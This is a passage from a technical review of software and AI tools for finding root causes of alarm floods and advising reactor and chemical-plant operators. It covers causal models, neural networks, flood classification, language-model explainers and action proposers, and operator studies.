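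One fault was a pressuriser relief valve that failed open, as at Three Mile Island. Steam escaped, and the pressure and water level fell. Both scores ranked the open valve first. The program ranked a leak elsewhere in the pressuriser second, as such a leak has almost the same effects. The two faults were distinguished by the level in the relief tank, which collects steam from the valve. The level rises when steam escapes through the valve, but the model predicts that it falls if the leak is elsewhere.

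In another test, the researchers injected extra boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and reduces the reactor's power. For several minutes the only sign was a rising level in the volume control tank, because the charging water now came mostly from a different tank. Then temperatures and pressure fell. Six other candidate causes explained many of these changes, but only the injection explained both the loss of power and the rising tank level.

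The program also ranked the correct cause first when the charging pump failed, but it explained only five of the six observations. It did not explain the change in the letdown flow, which carries water out of the coolant circuit and back to the tank. Charging water normally cools the letdown. Without this cooling, the letdown flow first rose and then fell as the hot water turned to steam. The model left out both the cooling and the steam. Such a gap lowers the score of the correct cause and could change the ranking if another cause scored almost as high.

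The three correct answers are encouraging, but the tests were easier than a real alarm flood. Song and colleagues treated any visible rise or fall as an alarm, even if the reading had not reached its setpoint. Their list of sensors gives no alarm setpoint for the relief tank's level, which distinguished the open valve from a leak, so a program that received only real alarms would not have had that information.

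### Learning the causal map from data

Drawing a causal model by hand takes up experts' time, so some researchers try to learn the causal links from plant data. But one reading can change after another without being affected by it, when a single fault disturbs both at different speeds. A slow-changing reading, such as a tank's level, depends mostly on its own value a minute earlier, and common statistical tests can mistake this persistence for an outside influence.

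*Suppressing Spurious Causal Chains in Alarm-Triggered Alarm Phenomena* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that separates a reading's own tendency from the influence of other readings. The method keeps the significant links, removes any loops, and searches for a simpler graph that still fits the data. It reduced redundant links in several faults on the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a real chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. Because the graph has no loops, it cannot represent the feedback that automatic controllers rely on.

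There may also be too little data. *LMT* (2026) describes a way to learn a causal graph from the text of alarm messages. Its factory data set contained only 97 alarm events from one week, because the machine often stops at an alarm and waits for someone to fix the problem. Serious events at nuclear plants are much rarer, so a nuclear version would have to learn mainly from simulator data.

### Learning which alarms to expect

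Software can help with diagnosis without naming a cause. If it learns which alarms normally accompany an event, the others stand out. EPRI did this in 2003 by comparing the logs of similar reactor trips. Researchers at the Institute for Energy Technology later tried it with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting numerical weights to fit examples. They did the work for Idaho National Laboratory, which was helping American plants modernise their control rooms. In an old control room, a trip might bring 20 to 30 alarms spread over several panels, while the new digital systems put 150 to 200 on one screen.

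Langstrand, Nguyen and McDonald (2019), in *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5*, ran a reactor simulator 11 times and recorded 655 plant readings and 751 alarm signals. They trained one type of network to predict from the readings which alarms should be on. Most alarms were off most of the time, so a network could be highly accurate by predicting that every alarm was off. The researchers therefore tripled the samples that contained an active alarm and stopped using accuracy as their measure.

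They also tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs the original. After training on normal events only, it should reconstruct familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the input and its reconstruction marks an unexpected alarm. This worked for many alarms after a manual reactor trip, but the network failed to learn that the "manual reactor trip" alarm was itself normal in that event. That alarm accounted for 3,232 of the 3,243 errors on the validation data. In a live test with a trip followed by a coolant leak, an experienced operator checked the display and found both correct and incorrect decisions.

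Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen (2020), in *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5*, continued with 20 simulator runs and a network designed for sequences. The network takes ten seconds of plant readings and predicts the state of every alarm, with 0 for off and 1 for on. The program subtracts this prediction from the alarm's actual state and flags the alarm as unexpected if the difference is above 0.8.

In a normal shutdown from 8% power, the number of alarms grew from 11 to 40. All 40 were normal, but the network wrongly flagged six. It correctly flagged three more when the researchers added faults in a steam-flow instrument and a feedwater pump. When they then simulated a broken steam pipe, the total rose to 89, and the network flagged 46 of the new alarms. This was correct, since almost none of them belong to a normal shutdown, but the crew would still have had dozens of alarms to read. The method removes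 many alarms only when the network has learned the main event.

The other main test used a larger event. The network had learned the 105 alarms that follow a reactor trip and emergency injection when neither is needed. The researchers then simulated a small coolant leak that made both necessary. The leak also produced 105 alarms, of which the network flagged 36. It flagged only ten of the first 77. Seven of those ten pointed to the cause of the trip and three to rising humidity in the containment. It flagged 26 of the last 28, so the list became crowded again as the leak developed.

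Idaho National Laboratory asked two former licensed operators of the simulated plant to review the results. They declined to say whether the network had suppressed the right alarms, because the report lacked the necessary detail. Their comments on the individual tests were critical. In the leak test, they said, an operator would already be watching pressure and level fall and would trip the reactor by hand. After the steam-pipe break, 89 alarms would not lead an operator quickly to the cause. The closing of the main steam valves, for instance, is abnormal but only a consequence of the break.

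That criticism applies to the whole approach, because an unexpected alarm can still be a consequential one. The review suggested a better use, in which a single unexpected alarm could prompt the crew to close the backup valve if a relief valve opened. It also recommended showing the network's results on a separate screen and leaving the normal alarm list unchanged. Langstrand and colleagues had planned to compare the network with an alarm system designed by human experts, but the pandemic and limited simulator access prevented this.

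### Matching a flood to earlier ones

Alarm-flood classification compares a new flood with earlier floods whose causes engineers know. A close match suggests the same root cause, which an advisory tool could use to select a procedure. But floods from the same fault are rarely identical, because minor alarms may appear in one and not another, and the order of the alarms changes with the size of the fault. Some floods have no earlier counterpart, and the program should detect these.

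*Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods* (Manca and Fay, 2024) presents a method called CASIM. It turns each alarm into a line that is high while the alarm is on and low while it is off. It slides many short patterns along these lines and records how well they match, which gives at least 672 numbers for each flood. Ten simple classifiers use these numbers to estimate the most likely cause. A final step compares the result with the results for known floods and labels the new flood as unfamiliar if the difference is too large.

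The researchers used test data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that produced 310 floods, which they sorted into 14 classes of 3 to 48 floods each. To test how well the methods recognise new kinds of flood, they repeatedly left one class out of the training data. The table compares CASIM with four earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of known floods that a method puts in the right class and the share of new kinds of flood that it recognises as new.

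| Method | What it compares | Known floods classified correctly (median of tests) | Balanced accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIM | Patterns over time in several alarms at once | 100% | 94.7% |
| WDI-1NN | Which alarms came on | 92.3% | 87.5% |
| EAC-1NN | How early each alarm first came on | 87.1% | 71.1% |
| ACM-SVM | Which alarms were on together | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| MBW-LR | How often and how early alarms came on | 76.9% | No adjustable threshold |

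At its best threshold, CASIM had a balanced error rate of 5.3%. Manca and Fay found that threshold by trying a thousand values on the test floods, so the error rate would probably be somewhat higher at a plant that had to choose one in advance. Averaged over all thresholds, CASIM's balanced accuracy was 87.9%. Just checking which alarms had come on worked surprisingly well for known floods, but recognised new kinds of flood reliably only within a narrow range of thresholds.

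With only the first ten minutes of alarms, CASIM and the best of the competing methods classified between 63% and 66% of known floods correctly. CASIM needed up to an hour to reach its peak accuracy. That delay may be acceptable in a slow chemical process, but a reactor crew makes some of its most important decisions in the first few minutes.

*Addressing Uncertainty in Online Alarm Flood Classification Using Conformal Prediction* (Manca, Kunze and Fay, 2024) handles uncertainty early in a flood with a statistical method that can return a set of likely classes instead of a single guess. Tamascelli borrows a technique from language software, using a separate model for each kind of fault to learn which alarms tend to occur near one another. As a new flood develops, each model predicts the accompanying alarms and gains points when it is correct.

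Results from a simulated plant may not hold in a real one. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 programs for detecting disturbances, an easier task than naming their cause, on data from a simulated chemical process and a real liquid-sodium facility. On the simulator, with false alarms limited to 0.1%, programs using classical methods detected every case in six of seven kinds of disturbance. Neural networks detected at least 89% of cases in two kinds. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real data, and the neural networks had the lowest. Blakely designed the disturbances to imitate deliberate attacks, so the figures do not apply directly to alarm floods, but they are a reason to distrust a score from the simulated Tennessee Eastman process alone.

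### Data, unfamiliar faults and explanations

Experts can build a causal model without examples of faults, but they have to describe the plant. Song and colleagues modelled one system with 14 sensors and still left out effects that mattered. The type of simulator they used has 751 alarm signals. Neural networks require people to prepare examples instead of describing equipment. Langstrand and colleagues needed about four hours to set up and check each new scenario and 10 to 15 minutes to train a network on it. They would have to repeat this for every event the network should recognise, and nuisance alarms in the training data could spoil the result. Classification needs several examples of each fault, labelled with the correct cause. It is also unclear how much testing a learned model needs before a plant can rely on it.

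A classifier with no check for novelty is the riskiest option for unfamiliar faults, because it must assign each one to a cause it was trained on. Kim, Oh and colleagues report in *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions* (2026) that conventional AI models for reactor coolant pumps often fail to detect faults that were absent from their training data. A network for expected alarms is safer because most alarms from an unfamiliar fault should stand out, although there may be too many of them to help.

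A causal model can identify a fault that has never happened, if the model includes the equipment involved. If it doesn't, the model will still rank a cause first, but that cause will be wrong. In *A Robust Hybrid Framework Combining Deductive Temporal Logic and Machine Learning*, Mehrpouyan (2025) makes a similar criticism of both rule-based and learned monitors. Rule-based monitors are easy to interpret but struggle with many variables and with new anomalies. Learned monitors adapt to complex patterns, but their reasoning is often hard to follow and they also miss threats they haven't seen before.

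The causal model's answer is clearly easier for an operator to check. For the open relief valve, the program can show the path from the valve to the rising readings in the relief tank and the falling pressure, and the operator can compare each step with a gauge. In the pump test, an operator could have seen that the letdown flow did not fit. Manca and Fay acknowledge that CASIM's pattern matching makes its classifications hard for an operator to follow. The network's list of unexpected alarms is easy to read, but the network gives no reason for treating the other alarms as expected.

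For a nuclear crew, this makes a causal model the better tool for identifying a root cause, at least in well-modelled systems. A network for expected alarms is more useful as a supplement on a separate screen, where it might draw attention to something the causal model omits.

### More than one fault at a time

Song and colleagues assumed a single root cause in each of their tests. They acknowledge that their program cannot distinguish alarm floods caused by one fault from those caused by several at once. A change in the ranking during an event may indicate a new fault, but does not prove that one has occurred.

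Their scores can even favour a fault that has not occurred. Suppose that two unrelated faults each raise six different alarms, so that twelve are on. For each fault, R₁ is 6 and R₂, with *o* as the number of alarms present, is 36/72, or 0.5. A third candidate, such as the loss of a shared power supply, would raise twelve alarms, nine of which happen to be on. Its R₁ is 9 and its R₂ is 81/144, or 0.56. The program would rank the loss of the power supply first, although the supply is working normally. The three missing alarms are evidence against it, but they do not outweigh the advantage of explaining alarms from both faults.

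Other methods rely more heavily on the assumption that faults occur one at a time. Ariamuthu Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris (2021) state this assumption in *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals*. Their program works out the most likely sequence of hidden faults behind a sequence of alarms and reports the fault that appears most often in that sequence. The operator therefore sees only one fault, even if the sequence switches from one fault to another halfway through.

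A classifier can learn a combination of faults as a separate class, but only from examples of that combination. The eight basic disturbances in Manca and Fay's data allow 28 pairs, and a real plant has far more possible faults. CASIM's remaining errors on known floods occurred when it could not distinguish between combinations of similar disturbances. A network for expected alarms does not assume a single cause, but it does not group alarms either, so the alarms from two faults appear in one list.

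Tao, Huang and Xiao (2026), in *MATERO-RCA*, search directly for sets of causes. Their program starts with a causal graph that engineers provide and learns from normal data how connected readings usually change together. For each plausible set of causes, it alters the suspect readings, and where necessary the readings they affect, until the event looks as normal as possible. This also lets it consider a faulty sensor, which changes only its own reading, as well as a physical fault that spreads. It then gives each set a score, and the lowest score wins:

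U = E + γn

*E* measures how abnormal the altered event still looks, *n* is the number of causes in the set, and γ is a fixed penalty for each cause. In tests on simulated and real industrial data, the method outperformed those Tao and colleagues chose for comparison.

The penalty is necessary because without it the program could keep adding causes to improve the fit. But it also means that the program adds a second fault only if doing so improves the fit by more than the penalty. Tao and colleagues assume that a real second fault will meet this condition. In the invented example of the failed pump and the nearly closed valve, this assumption fails at first. For the first minute the pump trip explains the low flow completely, so adding the valve would only raise the score. Once the standby pump is at full speed and the flow has still not recovered, the pump trip alone no longer fits. Whether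 the program then names the valve depends on the value chosen for γ before the event.

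## Tools that advise operators what to do

Once a crew has a likely root cause, it still has to open the right procedure and operate the right equipment. An advisory tool is software that suggests a diagnosis, a procedure or an action and leaves the decision to the operator. Researchers often call all three kinds of advice "decision support", but they fail in different ways. The table illustrates each kind with the cooling-water surge tank at Crystal River.

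| Kind of advice | Example | What a mistake costs | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the fault | "Leak in the cooling-water system" | Time, because the crew looks in the wrong place and may read later alarms in the light of the wrong fault | Other instruments. After a reactor trip, also symptom-based procedures, which work without a diagnosis |
| Pointing to the procedure | "Open AP-330" | A series of steps meant for another fault, while the right procedure stays closed | The entry conditions, which set out when the procedure applies |
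| Proposing or taking an action | "Refill the tank" | A change to the plant itself, which may be hard to reverse | An operator, if the tool only proposes. If the software acts by itself, only the automatic protection systems |

A tool can get one kind of advice right and another wrong. The surge-tank alarm covers both low and high levels, so a tool that always responded with AP-330, the procedure for loss of cooling water, would be wrong whenever the tank was too full. A tool could also correctly identify a leak but propose an action that emptied the tank faster. A language model made a similar mistake in tests on a simulated chemical plant.

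### From the alarm to the procedure

Crews have less written help with diagnosis before a reactor trip than after one. In *Diagnosis support frame between alarm and abnormal status in NPP*, presented at a 2021 meeting of the Korean Nuclear Society, Kim, Yoo and Park described this difference at the plants of their employer, Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power. After a trip, the crew checks the safety functions and then follows a diagnostic procedure that leads to the right emergency procedure. In a smaller disturbance, the operators have to use their training and experience to recognise the fault from alarms and readings, and then choose an abnormal operating procedure.

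The alarm response procedures could bridge this gap by naming the abnormal procedure to consider, so the Korean engineers counted how many do. In the reactor coolant system, 232 of 407 did (57%). For example, the response procedure for an alarm from the acoustic leak detectors on a coolant pipe names the abnormal procedure for coolant leakage. But only 10 of 325 did in the feedwater system, although seven abnormal procedures exist for it, and only 11 of 260 did in the systems for emergency injection and shutdown cooling. Across all five systems they counted, 336 of 1,546 did, or about 22%.

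The main reason is that an abnormal condition usually sets off a combination of alarms, while each alarm response procedure covers only one. Adding more cross-references would not solve the problem, because a single alarm may fit several abnormal procedures. At these plants, the operator has to consider the alarms together.

Kim, Yoo and Park also considered where to display a diagnosis. An alarm flood would bury it if it were just another line in the alarm list. A separate screen would keep it visible, but operators would have another screen to watch or a pop-up window to deal with. As a compromise, they proposed a permanent strip above the existing alarm list that would use the familiar alarm sounds and link to the abnormal procedure. They reported no test of this design sketch.

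Cho and Lee (2026), of the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, presented a fuller design at PSAM 18, a risk assessment conference, in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*. They started by asking what could go wrong at each stage of the operator's task. When watching for problems, an operator may miss one alarm among many or trust a failed sensor. The operator may also confuse two similar faults when diagnosing the cause, or misjudge the time available when planning a response. For each error, Cho and Lee chose information that might prevent it.

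The resulting screen has a yellow panel with the number and name of the most likely abnormal procedure, beside a button that opens it. Another panel shows how much time remains before the reactor trips. A diagram of the plant colours the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis red, orange or yellow. Below it, a table marks each entry condition of the procedure as true or false. If the software suspects a faulty sensor, a warning appears there too. The operator can select any of these items to see the readings behind it, with their setpoints and recent trends.

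The table of entry conditions is probably the most useful part. Each condition compares a reading with a fixed value, so an operator can check it without trusting the diagnosis. If the yellow panel shows a procedure and most of that procedure's entry conditions are false, either the diagnosis is wrong or the fault has not developed far enough for the procedure to apply. In both cases, the operator has good reason to wait before following the steps.

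The design of the yellow panel is more questionable. Cho and Lee argue that a tool should offer several candidate diagnoses, because many faults have overlapping symptoms. On their screen, however, the other candidates and the confidence in each appear only after the operator selects the panel, so an operator in a hurry would see only one diagnosis.

Cho and Lee have designed the screen but not yet tested it with operators, and they give no accuracy figures for the diagnoses. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure response time, diagnostic accuracy and situation awareness. They also warn that faulty instruments can cause errors in the AI models behind such a screen, and that these models, like other learned models, can perform poorly on unfamiliar events and real plant data.

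### Language models that explain a diagnosis

An operator can only judge a diagnosis if the reasons for it are clear. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write and answer questions, could explain those reasons in plain words. But they sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tried to avoid this by leaving the diagnosis to PRO-AID, a physics-based program that they connected to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024, *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*).

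PRO-AID contains equations that describe healthy equipment, based on the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Each equation links several sensor readings. The difference between its two sides is called the residual, and it should stay close to zero as long as the equipment and the sensors work. For a heat exchanger that passes heat from a hot stream to a cold stream of the same liquid, a simplified residual would be:

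r = F₁ × (hot inlet − hot outlet) − F₂ × (cold outlet − cold inlet)

F₁ and F₂ are the flows of the hot and cold streams, and the other terms are temperatures. Suppose both flows are 1, the hot stream cools from 300°C to 200°C, and the cold stream warms from 150°C to 250°C. The residual is then 100 − 100, or zero. If the sensor at the hot outlet reads 10°C too high, the hot stream seems to cool by only 90°C and the residual becomes 90 − 100, or −10.

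A single residual shows that something is wrong, but the fault could be in any of the sensors or in the heat exchanger itself. PRO-AID therefore uses several equations that rely on different combinations of sensors. Each known fault disturbs some residuals and leaves others at zero, and PRO-AID looks for the fault whose pattern matches the observed residuals. Where the plant has no sensor, PRO-AID can calculate the missing value from other readings. Unlike the signed graph that Song and colleagues used to find root causes, these equations account for the size of a change, but engineers have to fit them to data from healthy equipment.

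A program called the symbolic engine connects PRO-AID to GPT-4. It stores which residuals depend on which sensors and components, and gives GPT-4 the current diagnosis and the evidence for it. GPT-4 could take in only about 12 pages of text at a time, so the engine also had to select what was relevant. An operator can ask for the diagnosis, request an analysis of one sensor's data, or type any other question.

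The Argonne engineers tested the system on a loop that purifies liquid sodium, a coolant for some advanced reactors. The facility's operators added 10°C to the output of a temperature sensor at a heat exchanger's hot outlet. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero by more than measurement noise could explain. All five were calculated using that sensor's readings, and the pattern matched only one fault on PRO-AID's list. GPT-4 correctly reported a fault in the sensor. When the engineers asked why the system had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 explained that each would have disturbed a different set of residuals.

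Argonne said in a press release, quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, that the symbolic engine "acts to eliminate hallucinations". A test with one artificial sensor fault is too little evidence for that claim. The engine controls what GPT-4 reads, but Dave and colleagues describe no separate check on what GPT-4 writes. Its answers were less convincing when it had to interpret data by itself. Asked about a healthy sensor, it correctly concluded that the sensor was working normally, but it also reported that the readings were becoming less consistent and that their pattern had changed, which did not support that conclusion.

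More recent evidence favours Argonne's decision to keep the diagnosis separate. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by having them make the final diagnosis for 150 runs of the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. On average they chose the correct class out of six in 64.7% of cases, compared with 83.3% for a simple statistical classifier. When the models saw both the plant data and the classifier's answer, they reached 77.4%, still lower than if they had copied the classifier every time.

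The language models mostly failed by rejecting correct answers from the classifier. In 295 cases the classifier was right and a model had been wrong on its own, and the model's final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where only the model had been right, it switched to the classifier's wrong answer 15 times. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have given 92.8% accuracy. Kim had described the classifier's answer to the models as a prior expectation, not as physical evidence, which may have made them more likely to overrule it. But the gap remained when Kim explicitly told them to weigh the two sources.

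Language models can also diagnose faults directly from sensor data. Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, found that the models diagnosed best from summary statistics and often calibrated their predictions poorly when faults recurred. Language models may be more useful before an event, for preparing the model of the plant. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a system that builds a diagnostic model from a plant's documents. In a nuclear example, the system extracted more than 90% of the critical logic correctly. Engineers would have to find and correct the rest, but the system could still save much of the laborious modelling that causal methods require.

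### Language models that choose actions

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, let language models operate a simulated chemical plant that they built at Imperial College London. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor, then purifies the acetone in a distillation column. It has eight automatic control loops, 22 alarms and five pairs of pumps, each with one running and one on standby. It also has eleven interlocks, automatic protections that override all other commands when a reading passes a fixed limit, and six of them stop the plant.

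When a statistical monitor or an alarm signals a problem, a rule-based program or a language model ranks the possible faults. The software then searches a map of the plant for the equipment, alarms and actions connected with those faults. A language model uses the results to propose up to three commands. These can start a standby pump, change the production rate, adjust the target of a control loop within set limits, or operate a few auxiliary systems such as emergency cooling. They cannot change or bypass an interlock.

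The researchers were mainly interested in how to check a proposal before carrying it out. They compared five arrangements:

- no check beyond whether the command is valid
- a second call to the same language model, which acts as a judge
- a simulation of the next 30 minutes, which compares the proposal with doing nothing
- fixed rules, under which the proposal must cite real plant readings, identify the hazard and follow the required procedure steps
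- the same rules followed by a 30-minute simulation

The tests covered 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. With no language model in charge, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The table shows the number of stops with each model and check.

| Language model | No check | Judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
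| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every combination prevented some stops, often by starting a standby pump when the running one had failed. For three of the four models, the check made little difference. Llama, the smallest, improved greatly under the rules. Without a check, it did nothing in the four scenarios with a single failed pump. Under the rules, it had to complete a structured record of evidence and procedure steps, and it then started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz think the record itself may have guided the model, so the improvement may not have come from blocking bad proposals.

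Checks mattered more when a model could intervene repeatedly. In a separate set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes for as long as a fault lasted. The plant stopped nine times with no check, eleven times with the judge, five times with the simulation and five times with the rules. The judge approved some harmful proposals and rejected some that might have helped. It was the same model that made the proposals, so it may have been prone to the same errors.

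GPT-5 nano was better at diagnosing faults than at choosing how to respond. It ranked a true fault first in 15 of the 20 scenarios and had one among its top three in all 20. In one scenario, liquid leaked from the drum that collects condensed vapour at the top of the column. Without the simulation as a check, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, which made the controller draw out more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when nobody intervened. With the simulation as a check, the system cut production and reduced the flow out of the drum, which kept the plant running until the leak ended. Giving the models more information about the process did not reliably prevent such mistakes.

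In four other scenarios the condenser lost most of its cooling, and no single permitted action could keep the plant within its limits. The best advice in those cases was to hand over to a person or shut down in a controlled way. The number of plant stops is therefore a limited measure of safety. Avoiding a stop saves a chemical company money, but in a nuclear plant a reactor trip is often the safe response, and a tool that strongly favours avoiding one could make matters worse.

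The simulated plant also paused while the models worked, so they had unlimited time. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds to almost 7 minutes, depending on the model and the check. In the fastest scenario, the failure of a pump that returns liquid to the column, the plant stopped about 7 minutes after the fault. The slowest combination of model and check would have used all of that time on a single decision. The simulation used for checking was an exact copy of the plant, which no real operator has. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. All four models were small, and larger ones might choose better actions.

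### A reactor operator's examination

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested whether a language model knows enough about reactors to qualify as an operator. It used Gemma 4, a freely available 31-billion-parameter model that can run on a single workstation without a network connection. This makes the model easier to adopt for the many nuclear companies that are not allowed to send plant documents to an outside AI provider.

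The test consisted of 14 papers from the NRC's Generic Fundamentals Examination, seven for each of the two main Western reactor types. Each paper had 50 multiple-choice questions, and three of the 700 questions were unusable. The pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up. The researchers tried the model with and without extra training on other examination questions, and with and without passages from reference handbooks. The table gives the most informative combinations.

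| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| Original, with the better method of selecting passages | 64.6% | 0 of 14 |
| Extra training only | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| Extra training and handbook passages | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |

The best version scored close to the standard for a human candidate, but not reliably above it. It scored 83% on plain-text questions and 68% on those with a diagram, which is a drawback in a control room full of diagrams. On one 2015 exam paper it scored 68%, 11 points below its average for that reactor type. The original model's score dropped much less on that paper, so Hwang and colleagues suspect that the training questions covered some topics poorly. An operator who relied on the model would get no warning of such a gap.

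A better score would still be weak evidence that a model gives good advice in an emergency. The examination covered reactor physics, thermodynamics and how components work, but not emergency operating procedures or the rules of a particular plant, which candidates had to learn for a separate written examination and an operating test. A model could pass all 14 papers and still send a crew to the wrong procedure. The result also comes from one medium-sized model, and larger models may know more.

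### Carrying out the steps of a procedure

Even with the right procedure open, operators spend time finding the readings and controls it mentions. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) automated this search on a simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese plant with two reactors. The researchers first recorded where people clicked on the simulator's screens, then used the recordings to map the buttons, menus and readings, including each item's position and the menu that leads to it. AutoGraph matches the text of a procedure step to an item on this map, works out the clicks needed to reach it, and performs them itself.

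A typical step was to check whether pressure reading 2LBA10CP801C was 13.86 megapascals. To find it, an operator had to open the flowchart menu, the nuclear island system and the right diagram, then pick it out from neighbouring readings whose codes differed only in the last letter. AutoGraph also marks steps that need several clicks, because each appears in the procedure as a single instruction and operators may make mistakes between clicks.

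Six graduate students carried out five procedures with 29 such checks, and AutoGraph was faster in every comparison. The test favoured the software because the students had to circle each step on paper before doing it and cross it off afterwards. They were also not licensed operators. More importantly, every step only involved reading a value, so the test did not cover actions such as opening a valve or stopping a pump, where a wrong click would change the plant.

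AutoGraph carries out a procedure that someone else has chosen, so it can save the crew time but cannot correct a wrong choice. Xiao and colleagues propose linking it to a program that diagnoses the fault and retrieves the procedure. An error in the diagnosis could then pass quickly through all the later stages, unless an operator had to confirm the procedure before AutoGraph started it.

### What plants use now

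American nuclear plants adopted AI widely in 2026, but mainly for searching documents. In October, Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quoted an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations that year, and that most had accepted. The main product in the report is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, made by the Californian company Atomic Canyon.

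Atomic Canyon's virtual assistant, NIVA, launched in August with two functions, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). One answers questions in plain language from NRC guides, industry standards and EPRI's technical reports. The other finds past events at nuclear plants that resemble the one a user describes. Plants had tried both for six months before the launch, and the early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. A related product, Neutron, works with a single plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. The Diablo Canyon plant in California installed a version in 2024.

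These are tasks for an engineer at a desk. Neither function takes readings or alarms from the plant. An operator could describe an alarm to NIVA and receive a useful document, but the answer would depend on that description. A mistake would usually waste time or lead to a poor engineering decision that colleagues could still review. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a trial planned for late 2026. The assistant would come closer to identifying faults, though the company does not mention live alarms in its announcement.

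Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that the companies Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are adding AI to nuclear simulators for operator training and analysis. A simulator is a sensible place to start because a bad suggestion there does no damage and instructors can see how crews react to it.

Software that acts by itself is still experimental. In September 2026, engineers at Purdue University in Indiana adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported this as a first for the United States. Microsoft and the US Department of Energy are working on AI to automate reactor control as part of a $60 million partnership, according to *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026). Changing a reactor's power under planned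 conditions is a much narrower task than responding to an alarm flood, where the software would first have to work out what had gone wrong.

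## What operators need from alarms, and what experiments have found

After testing twelve Finnish nuclear operators on a simulator, Brookhaven National Laboratory concluded that they relied on alarms to notice that something was wrong, understand the event, plan a response, check equipment and review what had happened. Each use requires different information, so removing alarms can help with one and hinder another.

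| Use | What the operator needs | What alarm reduction may take away |
|---|---|---|
| Being alerted | A clear sign that something has changed, and where | Little, as long as the first important alarm stays |
| Understanding the event | The order of the alarms, the readings behind them and the links between systems | Consequential alarms that show how the fault spread |
| Planning a response | Which pumps, valves and power supplies are available | Alarms on idle equipment that the crew now wants to use |
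| Checking equipment | Signs that automatic actions have taken place | Alarms that the rules treat as normal for the event |
| Reviewing afterwards | Every alarm with its exact time | Anything missing from the permanent log |

Alarm reduction conflicts most directly with operators' use of alarms to check equipment. One of the Finnish operators explained that after a reactor trip, crews use many of the alarms to confirm that the plant has responded as expected. Post-trip rules remove these alarms first because they come on after every trip. With strict filtering, the crew would have to confirm each automatic action from another display.

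The best way to show alarms also changes during an event. At the start, the operators wanted to see which alarms were on and where they were in the plant. Fixed tiles suited this because operators could recognise an alarm by its position without reading it. Later they wanted to know what had started the event, so they preferred a message list with times, readings and setpoints. But the list became useless when many alarms arrived. Operators were reluctant to scroll to alarms they could not see, and most stopped scrolling when they got busy.

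Showing alarms on plant diagrams made it easier to connect them with the surrounding equipment. But on the test system, some alarms appeared only on detailed diagrams that the operator had to open, and the symbols did not show whether a reading was too high or too low. When asked to choose one arrangement, eight of the twelve operators preferred a small set of tiles for key alarms combined with a message list. Brookhaven National Laboratory recommended using tiles, lists and diagrams together, with an easy way to move between them.

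Other studies that the laboratory reviewed mostly support keeping some tiles. Kragt (1984) had 24 chemical plant trainees handle alarms on ordinary tiles, on tiles drawn on a screen, and as lines of text arriving one after another. They did worst with the text, especially when there were many alarms, probably because it hid the patterns that tiles reveal. In a 1987 study, however, ten people used either tiles or an advanced screen display, and neither was clearly better for detecting faults. The researchers saw no reason to build separate tile panels, but six of the ten participants were project staff, so the study is weaker evidence about working operators.

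### Rare faults and false alarms

Even a well-displayed alarm is of little use if operators do not believe it. Signal detection theory helps explain why they might not. The alarm system and the operator each have a sensitivity, which is the ability to tell a real fault from ordinary fluctuations, and a criterion, which is the amount of evidence needed to report a fault. An alarm's criterion is its setpoint. A better instrument can improve sensitivity, but moving the setpoint only reduces missed faults by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

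The chance that an alarm is true also depends on how common the fault is:

P(fault | alarm) = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

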